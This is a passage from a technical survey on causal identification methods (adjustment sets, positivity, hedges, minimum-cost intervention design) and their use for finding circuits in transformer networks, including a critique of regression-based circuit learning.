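If a set fails either requirement, the adjustment formula gives a wrong answer for some model with the same graph. For the IOI task, this rules out adjusting for the name mover L9H9 when studying the S-inhibition head L8H6, because L8H6 acts partly through L9H9. The complete criterion allows a few sets that the back-door criterion rejects, such as one containing a harmless side effect of M. But removing everything downstream of M from a valid set always leaves a set that satisfies the back-door criterion, so a researcher who uses the simpler criterion can still find an adjustment set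 whenever one exists. *A complete generalized adjustment criterion* (Perković, Textor and colleagues, 2015) extends the complete criterion to graphs with hidden common causes and to graphs that researchers know only in part. A network's graph is known exactly, so it doesn't need the extension.

Many sets may qualify, and some cost less to record than others. *A note on efficient minimum cost adjustment sets in causal graphical models* (Smucler and Rotnitzky, 2022) gives each variable a price, since a blood test costs more than a survey question. It then finds the cheapest valid set by computing a maximum flow through a network built from the causal graph. Price differences matter less for a transformer, because one ordinary pass produces all the activations and recording more of them mainly takes more storage.

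### The front door

Sometimes no adjustment set exists but the records still suffice. Suppose an unrecorded variable U influences both M and Y. M affects Y only through a recorded variable W, and U doesn't influence W directly. The records then give the effect in two steps. Nothing confounds M and W, so the plain association between them is M's effect on W. The only back-door path from W to Y runs through M, so adjusting for M gives W's effect on Y. Together,

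P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σ_w P(w | m) Σ_m' P(Y | w, m') P(m')

In a linear system, the two effects multiply. If one unit of M raises W by 0.5, and one unit of W raises Y by 2 with M held fixed, then one unit of M raises Y by 1.

This rarely applies in a transformer, because W would have to intercept all of M's effect on the output, and the skip connection carries M's contribution past any later component.

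### Positivity

If every variable in the graph is on record, the back-door criterion has an easy solution. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and every back-door path enters M through one of its parents, so adjusting for all of them blocks all such paths. This is the reasoning behind a classical result: with no hidden common causes, every causal effect is identifiable from observation. (With hidden common causes, a structure called a hedge can make identification impossible.)

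Chen and Darwiche (2024) state this result in the introduction to *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* and give its conditions later. They take a graph in which Z influences X and Y, X influences Y, and all three variables are recorded. Without further assumptions, the effect of X on Y is not identifiable, but it becomes identifiable if every value of X has positive probability at every value of Z that occurs. The classical theory assumes this condition, called positivity, and *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) uses "classical identifiability" to mean identifiability when every combination of recorded values has positive probability.

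In medicine, positivity fails if doctors give a drug to every severely ill patient, because there are then no records of such patients going without it. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes deterministic from stochastic positivity. Adding patients may fix a stochastic failure, where the sample happens to lack some combination of illness severity and treatment, but it can't fix a deterministic one, where that combination never occurs.

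*On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) points out that without positivity some of the required probabilities are conditional on events that never happen, and that cancelling a term from both sides of an equation fails if the term can be zero. According to *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022), the rules for deriving effects from records remain sound without full positivity if the treatment has positive probability given its recorded parents. Activations are continuous, and *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) finds that identification generally fails for continuous variables too without suitable positivity conditions, although particular identities can hold under weaker ones.

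### Why a network's records are ambiguous

A network violates even the relaxed condition, because each component is a fixed function of its inputs. In a network with an upstream value A, a component M = 2A and an output Y = M + A, raising M by 1 while holding A fixed raises Y by 1, so the true effect of M on Y is 1.

Suppose a researcher has recorded A, M and Y on a million prompts and knows the graph but not the formulas. The researcher fits Y = bM + cA. Since M is always 2A, the fit is perfect for any of the infinitely many pairs (b, c) with 2b + c = 3.

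| b, the supposed effect of M | c | Y when A = 1 and M = 2 | Y when A = 1 and M is set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 1 (true) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

Even a million records can't show which row is correct, because no prompt produces A = 1 with M = 3. A single patched pass produces that combination and outputs 4, which gives a second equation, 3b + c = 4. If the researcher is right that the system is linear, the two equations yield b = 1 and c = 1.

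Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for systems of on-off variables in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Without noise, no number of observations can determine how a mechanism responds to a combination of inputs that never occurs. They also consider the two models that fit the observations equally well but disagree about the largest share of interventions, and prove that any method using only the observations must, in the worst case, get at least half that share wrong on average.

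Their experiment with image classifiers shows that the ambiguity can matter in practice. They trained networks on images of three digits in which the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When a single digit was edited, the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases, and with labels based on colour equally often.

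A researcher who has the network's weights can work out M's effect, but evaluating the network's formulas at A = 1 and M = 3 takes a patched pass. Components close to the output are an exception. After an MLP in the last layer, only a final normalisation and the conversion to logits remain, so a program can compute the effect of a patch from stored activations with very little arithmetic.

### Recording less brings confounding back

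The argument below is against adjusting for only some of what M reads, which would let M still vary. It is a new derivation from the definitions above, and no published source seems to make it for network components.

Let R be everything that M reads, so that M = f(R). Adjusting for R blocks the back-door paths, but at R = r, M always equals f(r). The adjustment formula also needs the output Y at other values of M, which the records don't contain. If the researcher adjusts for only part of R, two prompts can agree on that part and still differ in M. They must then differ in the rest of R, since M depends only on R. In a transformer, R is the residual stream, and the skip connection carries this difference past M towards the output, so the rest of R is a common cause of M and Y.

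To see the size of the damage, add a second upstream value B to the example:

M = 2A + B

Y = M + A + kB

The true effect of M is still 1, and k is the strength of B's other route to the output. If the researcher records A but not B, M varies at each value of A, so positivity holds. But with A fixed, M rises by 1 only when B does, and Y then rises by 1 + k, so the adjusted estimate is 1 + k. At k = 0.5 the estimate is 50% too high, and at k = −1 the component appears to have no effect. Recording B as well removes this bias, but A and B completely determine M, so there are again infinitely many perfect fits.

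The estimate is right if k is zero, meaning that B affects later layers only through M. k can be zero, or close to it, because later layers needn't use everything in the stream. The skip connection guarantees that the route exists, but the route may have little effect. However, the researcher can't determine from the records whether k is small.

The front-door method has the same problem, because its second step requires W to vary while M stays fixed. W can't vary this way if it reads only M. If it also reads something else from the stream, the stream carries that to the output too, which confounds W with Y.

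Other fields work around positivity violations by assuming more about the causal graph. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) deals with surgery and anesthesia, whose effects are hard to separate because patients who have surgery also have anesthesia. For less extreme violations, it considers cases where the part of the confounder responsible for the violation affects the outcome only through intermediate variables that the treatment doesn't affect. This assumption may be plausible for some drugs, but it fits a transformer poorly, because the stream has a direct route to the output and most later components receive M's contribution along with everything else.

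Chen and Darwiche show that determinism can sometimes help. If a *hidden* variable is known to be a fixed function of its parents, an otherwise unidentifiable effect can become identifiable, even if nobody knows the function. They also show that some deterministic variables don't need to be recorded. These results could shorten the list of activations to store, but they don't supply the missing variation in M.

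### Learning circuits by regression

Some methods learn circuits from recorded activations anyway. CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced, treats every activation as a weighted sum of the activations that the network computes before it. It chooses the weights a_ij to minimise

Σ_j (x_j − Σ_i a_ij x_i)² + λ Σ |a_ij|

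summed over all prompts, where i runs over the locations earlier than j. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the Lasso penalty, which pushes weak weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight is an edge in the proposed circuit. The order of computation fixes the direction of the edges, so the regression doesn't have to work it out.

For their benchmark, Yin and colleagues pooled clean and corrupted prompts and averaged each activation over token positions. Pooling makes the activations more varied, but changing the prompt alters many components at once and doesn't vary M separately from its inputs.

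They compare the cost with that of EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. Both need a forward pass per prompt to collect activations. By their count, EAP-IG then needs another forward pass and a backward pass, while CircuitLasso only has to solve the regression, which takes on the order of

n × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

operations for n prompts, L locations of width d and an optimisation error of ε. The length of the prompts doesn't matter here, because the activations are averages over tokens. CircuitLasso therefore gains on long prompts and loses when L is large. For a model with S layers whose MLPs are f times as wide as the stream, the paper states that CircuitLasso is certain to be cheaper on prompts longer than L(L − 1) / (24 S (2 + f) √ε) tokens, provided the prompt is much shorter than d.

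GPT-2 small has 12 layers and f = 4. With one attention and one MLP location per layer, L is 24, and the threshold is about 32 tokens for ε = 0.0001 and 320 for ε = 0.000001. "Certain" is too strong because the calculation drops constants, and the number of steps the solver needs also depends on how strongly the predictors correlate. In a residual stream, they are likely to correlate strongly. The measured times are better evidence. On one data-centre GPU, CircuitLasso averaged 16.3 seconds per benchmark task and EAP-IG averaged 49.1.

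### What linearity and sparsity have to supply

The records alone don't determine the weights. Linearity lets the regression extend what it learns from recorded combinations to new ones, but in the example with M = 2A, every pair with 2b + c = 3 still fits the records equally well. The penalty, which favours small weights, therefore determines which pair is chosen. The pair with the smallest |b| + |c| is b = 1.5 and c = 0, so a plain Lasso with a light penalty would overstate M's effect by nearly half and delete a real edge from A to Y.

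CircuitLasso first rescales each predictor to the same length. After rescaling, M and A are identical columns, so the penalty is the same for every split of the total weight between them, as long as neither weight is negative. The result therefore depends on how the solver runs. A solver that starts both weights at zero would divide the total equally and, after undoing the rescaling, report roughly b = 0.75 and c = 1.5. It would find both edges but get M's effect wrong by a quarter, and more data would not correct the error.

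Real activations are seldom exact multiples of one another, so they usually give the regression a little more information. Favoring sparse solutions can then identify the right edges if the true circuit is sparse and the predictors don't overlap too much. Both conditions are assumptions about the particular network and need to be checked by experiment.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the regression as a surrogate for the network, note that activations are deterministic, do not claim identifiability, and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They claim that CircuitLasso recovers which components depend on which. This is a weaker claim than saying that a recorded activation can replace a patched pass.

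### How well the recovered circuits hold up

The main test used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. The score was the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges a method wrongly adds or leaves out. Over 16 synthetic cases and the IOI task, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, EAP-IG averaged 2.98, and plain EAP, which doesn't use integrated gradients, averaged 3.61. The paper concludes that CircuitLasso matches the best gradient method in a third of the running time.

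The comparison looks less impressive next to a baseline that predicts no edges. The 16 synthetic cases have 53 true edges in total, so this baseline would average 3.31 errors per case, while CircuitLasso averages 2.34. CircuitLasso finds about 43% of the true edges, and in four cases it finds none. EAP-IG finds about half, and in only one case does it find none. A benchmark with so few edges can't show much about either method's accuracy, and the score doesn't test effect sizes.

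CircuitLasso is intended for use on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For GPT-2 small, each layer has 32,768 features, and the study recorded them on 8,551 sentences. Each regression therefore has almost four times as many unknown weights as observations. Even without exact duplicates among the features, infinitely many sets of weights could fit the data equally well, so the choice among them depends largely on the penalty.

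Some of the resulting edges seem to reflect confounding. One links a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry." When they test the circuits by ablating features inside the language model, the results are comparable to those of SHIFT, an intervention-based method, which is evidence that those features matter. Their ablation of single edges is weaker evidence because it sets a weight to zero in the regression and recalculates the regression's prediction, without using the language model.

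The same paper includes an application where recorded activations are enough. The task is to predict people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. The researchers train a sparse linear classifier on recorded features, pick out the features that track gender by hand, and set them to zero. For the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds and reached 81.5% accuracy, while SHIFT took 908 seconds and reached 77.1%. Recorded activations are enough here because the intervention is on the *classifier*, a weighted sum whose weights are known. The effect of deleting a feature is its weight times its value, so the researchers don't have to infer how the language model would have responded.

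For effects inside the language model, CircuitLasso could still provide a shortlist of edges to test by patching. Patching would catch spurious links like the one between hunger and "-self", but not the true edges that CircuitLasso missed. Such omissions made up 81% of its errors on InterpBench, where patching only the listed edges would have left more than half of the true ones untested.

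## Finding the cheapest set of interventions from the causal graph

When observational data can't identify an effect, we need an experiment. Directly setting the variable whose effect is in question may be expensive or impossible, but an experiment on a different variable sometimes identifies the same effect at lower cost.

Suppose doctors want to know how cholesterol affects heart disease. They can't set a patient's cholesterol directly, but they can assign patients to diets. Assume that diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, that some genes influence both appetite and cholesterol, and that income influences both diet and heart health. If nobody recorded the genes or the incomes, they are hidden common causes, which a causal graph shows as two-headed edges:

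diet → cholesterol → heart disease

diet ↔ cholesterol

diet ↔ heart disease

Records alone can't identify the effect of cholesterol on heart disease here. Adjusting for diet blocks the path cholesterol ← diet ↔ heart disease, but it opens the path cholesterol ↔ diet ↔ heart disease, because two arrows on that path point into diet. A trial that assigns diets at random cuts every arrow into diet, including both two-headed edges. Patients on the same diet still differ in cholesterol, and nothing now confounds those differences with heart disease, so comparing these patients gives the effect. The trial is a proxy intervention because it sets one variable to identify the effect of another. In a neural network, an unrecorded activation can be a hidden confounder, like the genes or the income in this example.

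### From surrogate experiments to minimum cost

In 2012, Bareinboim and Pearl worked out which effects become identifiable when researchers can run experiments on a given set of other variables. They called these surrogate experiments, and their method assumes data from experiments on every subset of that set. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim later extended the theory to an arbitrary collection of experiments, a problem known as general identifiability. In both cases, the experiments are given and the task is to decide whether they are enough to identify the effect.

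Kandasamy and colleagues (2019) looked for the fewest interventions that make *every* effect in a graph identifiable. They assumed that all interventions cost the same and that researchers can intervene on any variable. Such a plan would usually cost more than necessary for a researcher who needs only one effect.

Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022), in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, drop both assumptions and design for a single effect. (The journal version is *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2025).) Their problem has three inputs:

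- a causal graph with ordinary arrows and two-headed edges
- the effect to identify, P(Y | do(X))
- a cost C(v) for intervening on each recorded variable v, which is infinite if nobody can intervene on it

Observation is free. An experiment sets a group of variables A_i at the same time and costs the sum of their prices. The task is to choose experiments A_1, …, A_m that

minimise Σ_i Σ_{v in A_i} C(v)

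while making P(Y | do(X)) identifiable. Because identification leaves sampling error aside, so does the cost. Two plans with the same price may need very different numbers of patients or prompts to give a precise estimate.

With ten variables there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible experiments. A plan is a collection of experiments, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible plans, a number with 309 digits. The structure of the graph rules out nearly all of these plans.

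### Districts and hedges

The method starts by simplifying the query. Delete X from the graph and let S contain Y and all its remaining ancestors. If V is the set of all recorded variables, P(Y | do(X)) is identifiable exactly when

Q[S] = P(S | do(V \ S))

is identifiable. Q[S] is the distribution of S when the experimenter sets everything else. In the cholesterol example, S contains only heart disease, because diet no longer reaches the heart once cholesterol is deleted.

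A district is a set of variables connected to one another by paths of two-headed edges. Suppose for now that S is a single district. A set F is a hedge for S if it meets three conditions:

- F contains all of S and at least one other variable (S ⊊ F).
- F is a district, using only two-headed edges between its own members.
- Every variable in F has a directed path to S that stays inside F (F = Anc_F(S), where Anc means ancestors and includes S itself).

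Diet, cholesterol and heart disease form a hedge. The variables in a hedge influence S and are also linked to it by hidden causes, and the records can't separate that influence from the effect of the hidden causes. Shpitser and Pearl introduced hedges in 2006. *Fast Proxy Experiment Design for Causal Effect Identification* (Elahi, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the work on minimum cost, notes that the original definition didn't match non-identifiability exactly, and uses the version above because it does.

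Intervening on a member of a hedge cuts the two-headed edges that connect it to the other members, so that hedge no longer prevents us from identifying Q[S]. An experiment on a set A therefore identifies Q[S] exactly when A contains at least one variable from every hedge (in computer science terms, A "hits" every hedge) and none from S. A can't include members of S because setting a variable destroys the information about how it behaves by itself.

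For a single district, one experiment is always enough. If a collection of experiments identifies Q[S], one of them must hit all the hedges by itself, so the researcher can drop the rest. There are therefore at most 2^(|V| − |S|) intervention sets to consider, or 512 if there are ten variables and S contains only the outcome.

Some variables have to be in every solution. Suppose p has an arrow into S and also shares a hidden cause with a member of S. Then S and p form a hedge, and only an intervention on p can hit it because p is its only member outside S. For example, if an unmeasured gene directly influenced both cholesterol and heart disease, no diet trial could identify the effect of cholesterol. Any sufficient experiment would have to set cholesterol itself, regardless of cost.

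The cheapest set of interventions includes only variables in the hedge hull of S, which is the union of all hedges for S. The search for the hull starts with all variables and keeps only those connected to S by two-headed edges. Of these, it keeps only those with a directed path to S. The two steps repeat on the remaining variables until neither removes any more, which takes at most |V| rounds. If only S is left, the records identify the effect without an experiment.

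### A small hitting-set problem

Suppose we want the joint effect of a and c on an outcome s, in a graph with two further variables, b and d:

b → a, b → c, d → c, a → s, c → s

a ↔ b, b ↔ c, c ↔ d, b ↔ s, d ↔ s

The intervention costs are a = 3, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1. Deleting a and c leaves s with no other ancestors, so S = {s}. Neither parent of s directly shares a hidden cause with s, so no variable has to be in every solution.

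A minimal hedge is one that contains no smaller hedge. It is enough to hit these, because anything that hits a minimal hedge also hits every larger hedge around it. Leaving out s itself, the minimal hedges are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. No single variable is in all three, and three pairs hit them all:

| Variables set | Hits {a, b} with | Hits {b, c} with | Hits {c, d} with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
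| a and c | a | c | c | 6 |
| b and c | b | b and c | c | 7 |
| b and d | b | b | d | 5 |

The direct experiment on a and c costs 6. The cheapest solution costs 5 and sets neither of the variables whose effect we want. Once the experimenter sets b and d, all five two-headed edges are gone, and

P(s | do(a, c)) = P(s | a, c, do(b, d))

so the association of s with a and c in the experimental data gives their effect. This works only if a and c still vary after b and d are set.

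### An exact algorithm

Checking every hedge is feasible in a graph this small, but the number of hedges can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Elahi and colleagues describe a graph with two variables at each level, where each way of choosing one variable per level gives a different minimal hedge. With 40 variables, the graph has 20 levels and 2²⁰ such hedges, or about a million.

The exact algorithm of Akbari and colleagues looks for hedges only as it needs them. It sets aside the parents that every solution must include, computes the hull of what remains, and then alternates between two steps:

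1. Remove the cheapest variable outside S from the hull, recompute the hull, and continue until the next removal would leave only S. The last hull before that point is a hedge, and the algorithm records it.
2. Find the cheapest set that hits every recorded hedge. If this set, together with the parents set aside earlier, identifies the effect, stop. Otherwise compute the hull that remains after the intervention and return to step 1.

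In the example, step 1 first removes d, the cheapest variable, leaving a, b and c. It then removes a, which costs the same as c, leaving {b, c}. Removing c would leave only s, so {b, c} is the first recorded hedge.

| Round | New hedge | Cheapest set that hits all recorded hedges | Cost | Hedge it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {b, c} | {c} | 3 | {a, b} |
| 2 | {a, b} | {b} | 4 | {c, d} |
| 3 | {c, d} | {b, d} | 5 | none |

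The result is optimal because every valid intervention must include at least one variable from each recorded hedge. The cost in each round is therefore a lower bound on the cost of the true solution, and in round 3 a valid intervention reaches that bound. The graph has six hedges, including the larger ones, and the algorithm needed three. Akbari and colleagues found that in random graphs, too, the algorithm usually stops after discovering a small share of the hedges.

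A researcher who runs out of time can stop early and intervene on the latest set plus every variable left in the hull. After round 2, this would mean intervening on b, c and d, at a total cost of 8. The total can exceed the minimum by at most the cost of the leftover variables, which is 3 + 1 = 4 here. The actual excess is 3.

### Limits on any algorithm

Akbari and colleagues prove that the minimum-cost problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed intervention identifies the effect, but no known algorithm finds the cheapest intervention in polynomial time on every graph, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

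The proof translates a known hard problem, minimum vertex cover, into a causal graph. Vertex cover asks for the cheapest set of points in a network that touches every line between two points. For each line between points x and y, the proof adds two auxiliary variables, u and w, and builds the chain

u → x → y → w → s

with two-headed edges from u to x, y, w and s. These five variables form a hedge for s. The proof makes u and w so expensive that the cheapest intervention never includes them, so it has to hit each hedge at x or y. It therefore picks at least one end of every line, which is exactly a vertex cover. A fast method for choosing interventions would then also solve vertex cover quickly. Unequal prices aren't the source of the difficulty, since the result still holds when every intervention costs the same.

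A similar construction turns any hitting-set problem into a causal graph, which also limits how closely a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum cost. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than logarithmic in the number of variables.

For the hitting-set step, a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the variable with the lowest price per newly hit hedge comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum total price. In the example, it picks d first (1 for one hedge) and then b (4 for two), which happens to be optimal. But the complete procedure may take exponential time, because it may have to discover exponentially many hedges. These worst-case results don't show that the problem is hard on the graphs researchers meet in practice.

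### Approximation by minimum cuts

Two heuristics in the same paper work without searching for hedges. Once the parents that every solution must include are removed, each remaining hedge contains a parent of S and a chain of two-headed edges from that parent to S. The first heuristic finds the cheapest set of variables whose removal breaks all such chains. This is a minimum-cut problem, which standard maximum-flow algorithms solve in at most cubic time in the number of variables. The second heuristic finds the cheapest set whose removal breaks all directed paths to S from the variables that share a hidden cause with S.

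Either cut hits every hedge, so the resulting experiment is always sufficient. It may cost more than necessary, because the heuristic also breaks chains that don't belong to any hedge. In the example, both heuristics return the cheapest set, b and d.

Akbari and colleagues tested the heuristics on random graphs in which each possible arrow was present with probability 0.35 and each possible two-headed edge with probability 0.25. Intervention costs ranged from 1 to 4, and they ran 40 trials for each graph size. The heuristics were much faster than the exact algorithm, and in most cases their solutions cost little more than the optimum. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. At these densities, with a single outcome and equal costs, it only limits the first heuristic's average cost to 1/0.25 = 4 times the average optimum, and the second's to 1/0.35, or about 2.9 times.

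Elahi and colleagues later proposed another polynomial-time heuristic, which looks for the cheapest intervention that makes adjustment possible. In tests on 500 random graphs with up to 200 variables, it found cheaper solutions on average than either older heuristic at every graph size.

### One formula instead of many hedges

The same paper also gives a much faster way to find exact solutions. This method encodes the procedure for computing the hedge hull as a logical formula and passes the formula to an existing solver, so it never lists hedges.

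Suppose the hull contains m variables outside S. Each variable v_i gets a series of true-or-false marks, x_{i,0} to x_{i,m+1}. The first mark is true if the experimenter leaves v_i alone and false if they intervene on it. The later marks track whether v_i is still in the hull after each round of pruning. Members of S always count as true. The rules are:

- In odd rounds, if v_i was in the hull before and has an arrow to a variable that stays in, v_i stays in too.
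- In even rounds, the same holds for two-headed edges, in both directions.
- After the last round, no variable outside S may remain.

These are hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy. Each variable also has a soft clause, "leave v_i alone", weighted by the cost of intervening on that variable. A weighted partial MAX-SAT solver then satisfies all the hard clauses and the greatest possible total weight of soft clauses. In the worked example, the soft clauses have a total weight of 11. Leaving a and c alone satisfies 6 of that weight, and intervening on b and d costs the remaining 5. a and c can then be pruned, because all their two-headed edges lead to b or d.

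The clauses also translate directly into an integer linear program, where each mark is 0 or 1. "Not p, or q, or not r" becomes

(1 − p) + q + (1 − r) ≥ 1

The integer version makes it easier to add further constraints, such as a limit on how many variables an experiment may set.

Both new versions solve the same NP-hard problem, so their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. But each version solves a single problem of moderate size, while the old algorithm may have to solve exponentially many hitting-set problems, each of which is hard.

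Elahi and colleagues compared the three exact methods on 100 random graphs with 20 to 100 variables and edge probabilities from 0.01 to 1. On average, the integer program was ten to a hundred times as fast as the 2022 algorithm, and MAX-SAT was 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. In a further test, MAX-SAT took about 230 seconds on average for graphs with 500 variables, about as long as the 2022 algorithm took for graphs with 40. A graph with one variable for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would be well below 500 variables, although structured graphs may be harder or easier than random ones of the same size.

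### Several districts and other kinds of cost

If S splits into several districts, each district needs an experiment that intervenes on at least one variable in each of its hedges and on none of its own members. One experiment may serve several districts, but separate experiments can have a much lower total cost. In one of Akbari and colleagues' examples, S consists of the districts {s1, s3} and {s2}. Setting s1 in one experiment and s2 in another costs 1 + 1 = 2 and identifies everything. Setting both in the same experiment fails because each district loses information about its own member. Any single experiment that suffices costs at least 10.

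The planner must therefore decide which districts to serve together. Nine districts can be grouped in 21,147 ways, and the simplest exact method tries them all. A better method finds the cheapest experiment for each of the 511 non-empty sets of districts, then chooses the cheapest combination that covers all nine. The MAX-SAT formula encodes the grouping, and its size grows only with the square of the number of districts. In tests with 20 variables and up to nine districts, the running time of the MAX-SAT method rose polynomially, while that of the 2022 algorithm rose exponentially. If nobody can intervene on members of S, one experiment is again enough.

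Costs don't have to be additive, either. Two experiments may share equipment, or one may rule out the other. Akbari and colleagues show that a single experiment still suffices for a single district as long as adding experiments never lowers the total cost. The exact algorithm still works if each *set* of variables has its own cost, but the greedy rule loses its guarantee. Additive costs fit forward passes badly, since overwriting ten activations in one pass takes about as much compute as overwriting one.

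### How much the first few interventions help

A related result suggests that a few interventions can reveal a lot about a causal system, at least in linear models. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Iterative Identification Closure*, consider systems in which every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and some noise terms share hidden causes. They ask what share of all the weights in the graph can be determined from the data, rather than how to identify one effect most cheaply.

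Intervening on a variable identifies the weights on its outgoing arrows. Their method then subtracts these known contributions from the variables they feed into, which leaves fewer unknown weights there. That may make the remaining ones identifiable, and so on through the graph. They applied the method to 1,881 random graphs with six variables each:

| Variables intervened on | Share of weights identified |
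|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 1 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 97.5% |

The first intervention closed more than half of the gap that the records had left, and the second closed more than a quarter. Ding and Zhang report that returns diminish after the first two or three interventions.

Intervening on two variables out of six covers a third of the graph, so this is weak evidence about intervening on two components out of thousands. On random graphs with 100 variables, the records already left less than 0.5% of the weights undecided, so interventions could add little. Ding and Zhang also attribute most of the gain to the spread of knowledge through the graph, because the outgoing arrows of the variables they intervened on make up only about 3% of all arrows. That figure is hard to reconcile with graphs that average six variables and 5.5 arrows, where a typical variable would account for about a sixth of the arrows.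 Finally, their numerical check tests whether small changes in the weights would show up in the data. A weight can pass this test even when two quite different values both fit the data, so the percentages may be somewhat too high.

### When the assumed graph is wrong

Everything above assumes that the causal graph is correct, and the two kinds of mistake in it have very different consequences. Suppose that, in the graph with a, b, c and d, the planner overlooks the hidden cause that d and s share. {c, d} then no longer appears to be a hedge, so the planner chooses to set only b, at a cost of 4. This costs 1 less than the correct plan but leaves the effect unidentified. Setting b leaves d, c and s related in the same way as diet, cholesterol and heart disease, so the calculation wrongly counts part of the hidden cause's influence as an effect of c.

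The researcher can sometimes detect such a mistake from the data. According to the planner's graph, d should provide no more information about s once b is set and a and c are known. But d does provide more information, and the researcher can check this without another experiment because d is already recorded.

Now suppose the planner instead adds a two-headed edge between a and s that doesn't exist. The plan must then include a, and the cheapest option is to set a and c at a total cost of 6. That is 1 more than necessary, but the answer is still right. Akbari and colleagues point out that adding edges to a graph never makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable, so a plan that suffices for a graph with extra edges also suffices for the true one. When the planner is unsure whether a hidden common cause exists, it is therefore safer to include it, even if that means an extra intervention. This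 guarantee doesn't cover an arrow drawn in the wrong direction, because the assumed graph is then missing an edge that the true graph has.

Simulations by Ding and Zhang gave similar results, again for random linear models. They added or removed up to 30% of the arrows or two-headed edges and checked which weights their method still classified correctly. Overlooking hidden common causes was the most harmful error, because the method then declared some weights identifiable that were not. Adding superfluous ones mostly caused it to miss identifiable weights. In every case, at least 96.4% of the weights it called identifiable were identifiable. But most weights in random graphs like these are identifiable, so a method that called every weight identifiable would also be right most of the time.

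## Combining a cheap intervention with adjustment, and where transformers prevent it

The algorithms in the previous section return a set of variables to intervene on, but the researcher must still derive a formula, which can be long, to calculate the effect from the experimental data. Elahi and colleagues also solve the narrower problem of finding the cheapest intervention after which ordinary adjustment gives the answer. This version has a fast algorithm, which can save a lot of money in medicine or economics but saves nothing in a transformer because of the skip connections and how forward passes are priced.

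### Adjustment after an intervention

Suppose an experimenter sets the variables in a set I, and P_I is the distribution of the resulting data. Elahi and colleagues call Z a generalized adjustment set for the effect of X on Y under this intervention if

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P_I(Y | X = x, Z = z) P_I(Z = z)

If I is empty, this is the usual adjustment formula. An ordinary adjustment set doesn't always exist, but a generalized one does, because the experimenter can choose I = X and adjust for nothing. The interesting cases are those where another I costs less.

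Adding numbers to the graph of diet, cholesterol and heart disease gives an example. Let A be diet, M cholesterol and Y the risk of heart disease. The unrecorded genes U1 and incomes U2 are independent, and each has variance 1.

A = U1 + U2

M = A + U1

Y = M + U2

The true effect of M on Y is 1. Intervening costs 10 on M and 2 on A.

| Data | Regression | Estimated effect of M |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Y on M | 1.2 |
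| Records | Y on M and A | 0 |
| After do(A) | Y on M | 1 |

The first estimate is too high because U2 raises Y directly and also raises M through A. Adjusting for A gives a worse estimate. Among people with the same A, anyone whose U1 is higher by 1 must have a U2 lower by 1. Their M is also higher by 1, but the lower U2 cancels M's effect on Y, so M appears to have no effect. Once the experimenter sets A, M varies only because of U1, which is unrelated to U2, so the plain regression gives the right answer at a cost of 2.

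Here Z is empty. To see a case that needs both an intervention and an adjustment, add a recorded common cause L, such as age, also with variance 1:

M = A + U1 + L

Y = M + U2 + L

Regressing Y on M after do(A) now gives 1.5, because age raises both M and Y. In the records alone, adjusting for L gives 1.2, and adjusting for both L and A gives 0. Only the combination of setting A and adjusting for L gives 1.

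### Finding both sets with a minimum cut

Elahi and colleagues find I and Z together by turning the causal graph into a network of priced nodes. As before, S contains Y and its remaining ancestors once X is deleted. The procedure first drops from X any variable that has no effect on Y once the others are set. It then runs as follows:

1. Delete the arrows from X into S. Any remaining association between X and S is confounding.
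2. Draw each hidden common cause as a node with arrows to the two variables it influences.
3. Replace each variable v with two linked nodes, "record v" at a price of zero and "set v" at the price C(v). For a hidden cause, both nodes have an infinite price.
4. Link "set v" to the "record" node of each of v's parents.
5. Find the cheapest collection of nodes whose removal disconnects the "record" nodes of X from those of S.

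The "set" nodes in this collection make up I, and the "record" nodes make up Z. Removing "set v" separates v from its parents, just as an intervention would. Leaving it in place links v's parents to one another, which accounts for the association that adjusting for a common effect can create between its causes. The last step is a minimum vertex cut, so the procedure runs in polynomial time.

In the example without L, two routes connect M to Y:

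record M – set M – record U1 – set A – record U2 – set Y – record Y

record M – set M – record A – set A – record U2 – set Y – record Y

"Set Y" has infinite weight, because an experiment that fixes the outcome can't show what affects it. "Record A" has zero weight but cuts only the lower route. "Set M" and "set A" each cut both routes, with weights of 10 and 2, so the procedure sets A and adjusts for nothing. Adding L creates a third route, from "set M" through "record L" to "set Y". Recording L cuts this route and has zero weight, so the total stays at 2.

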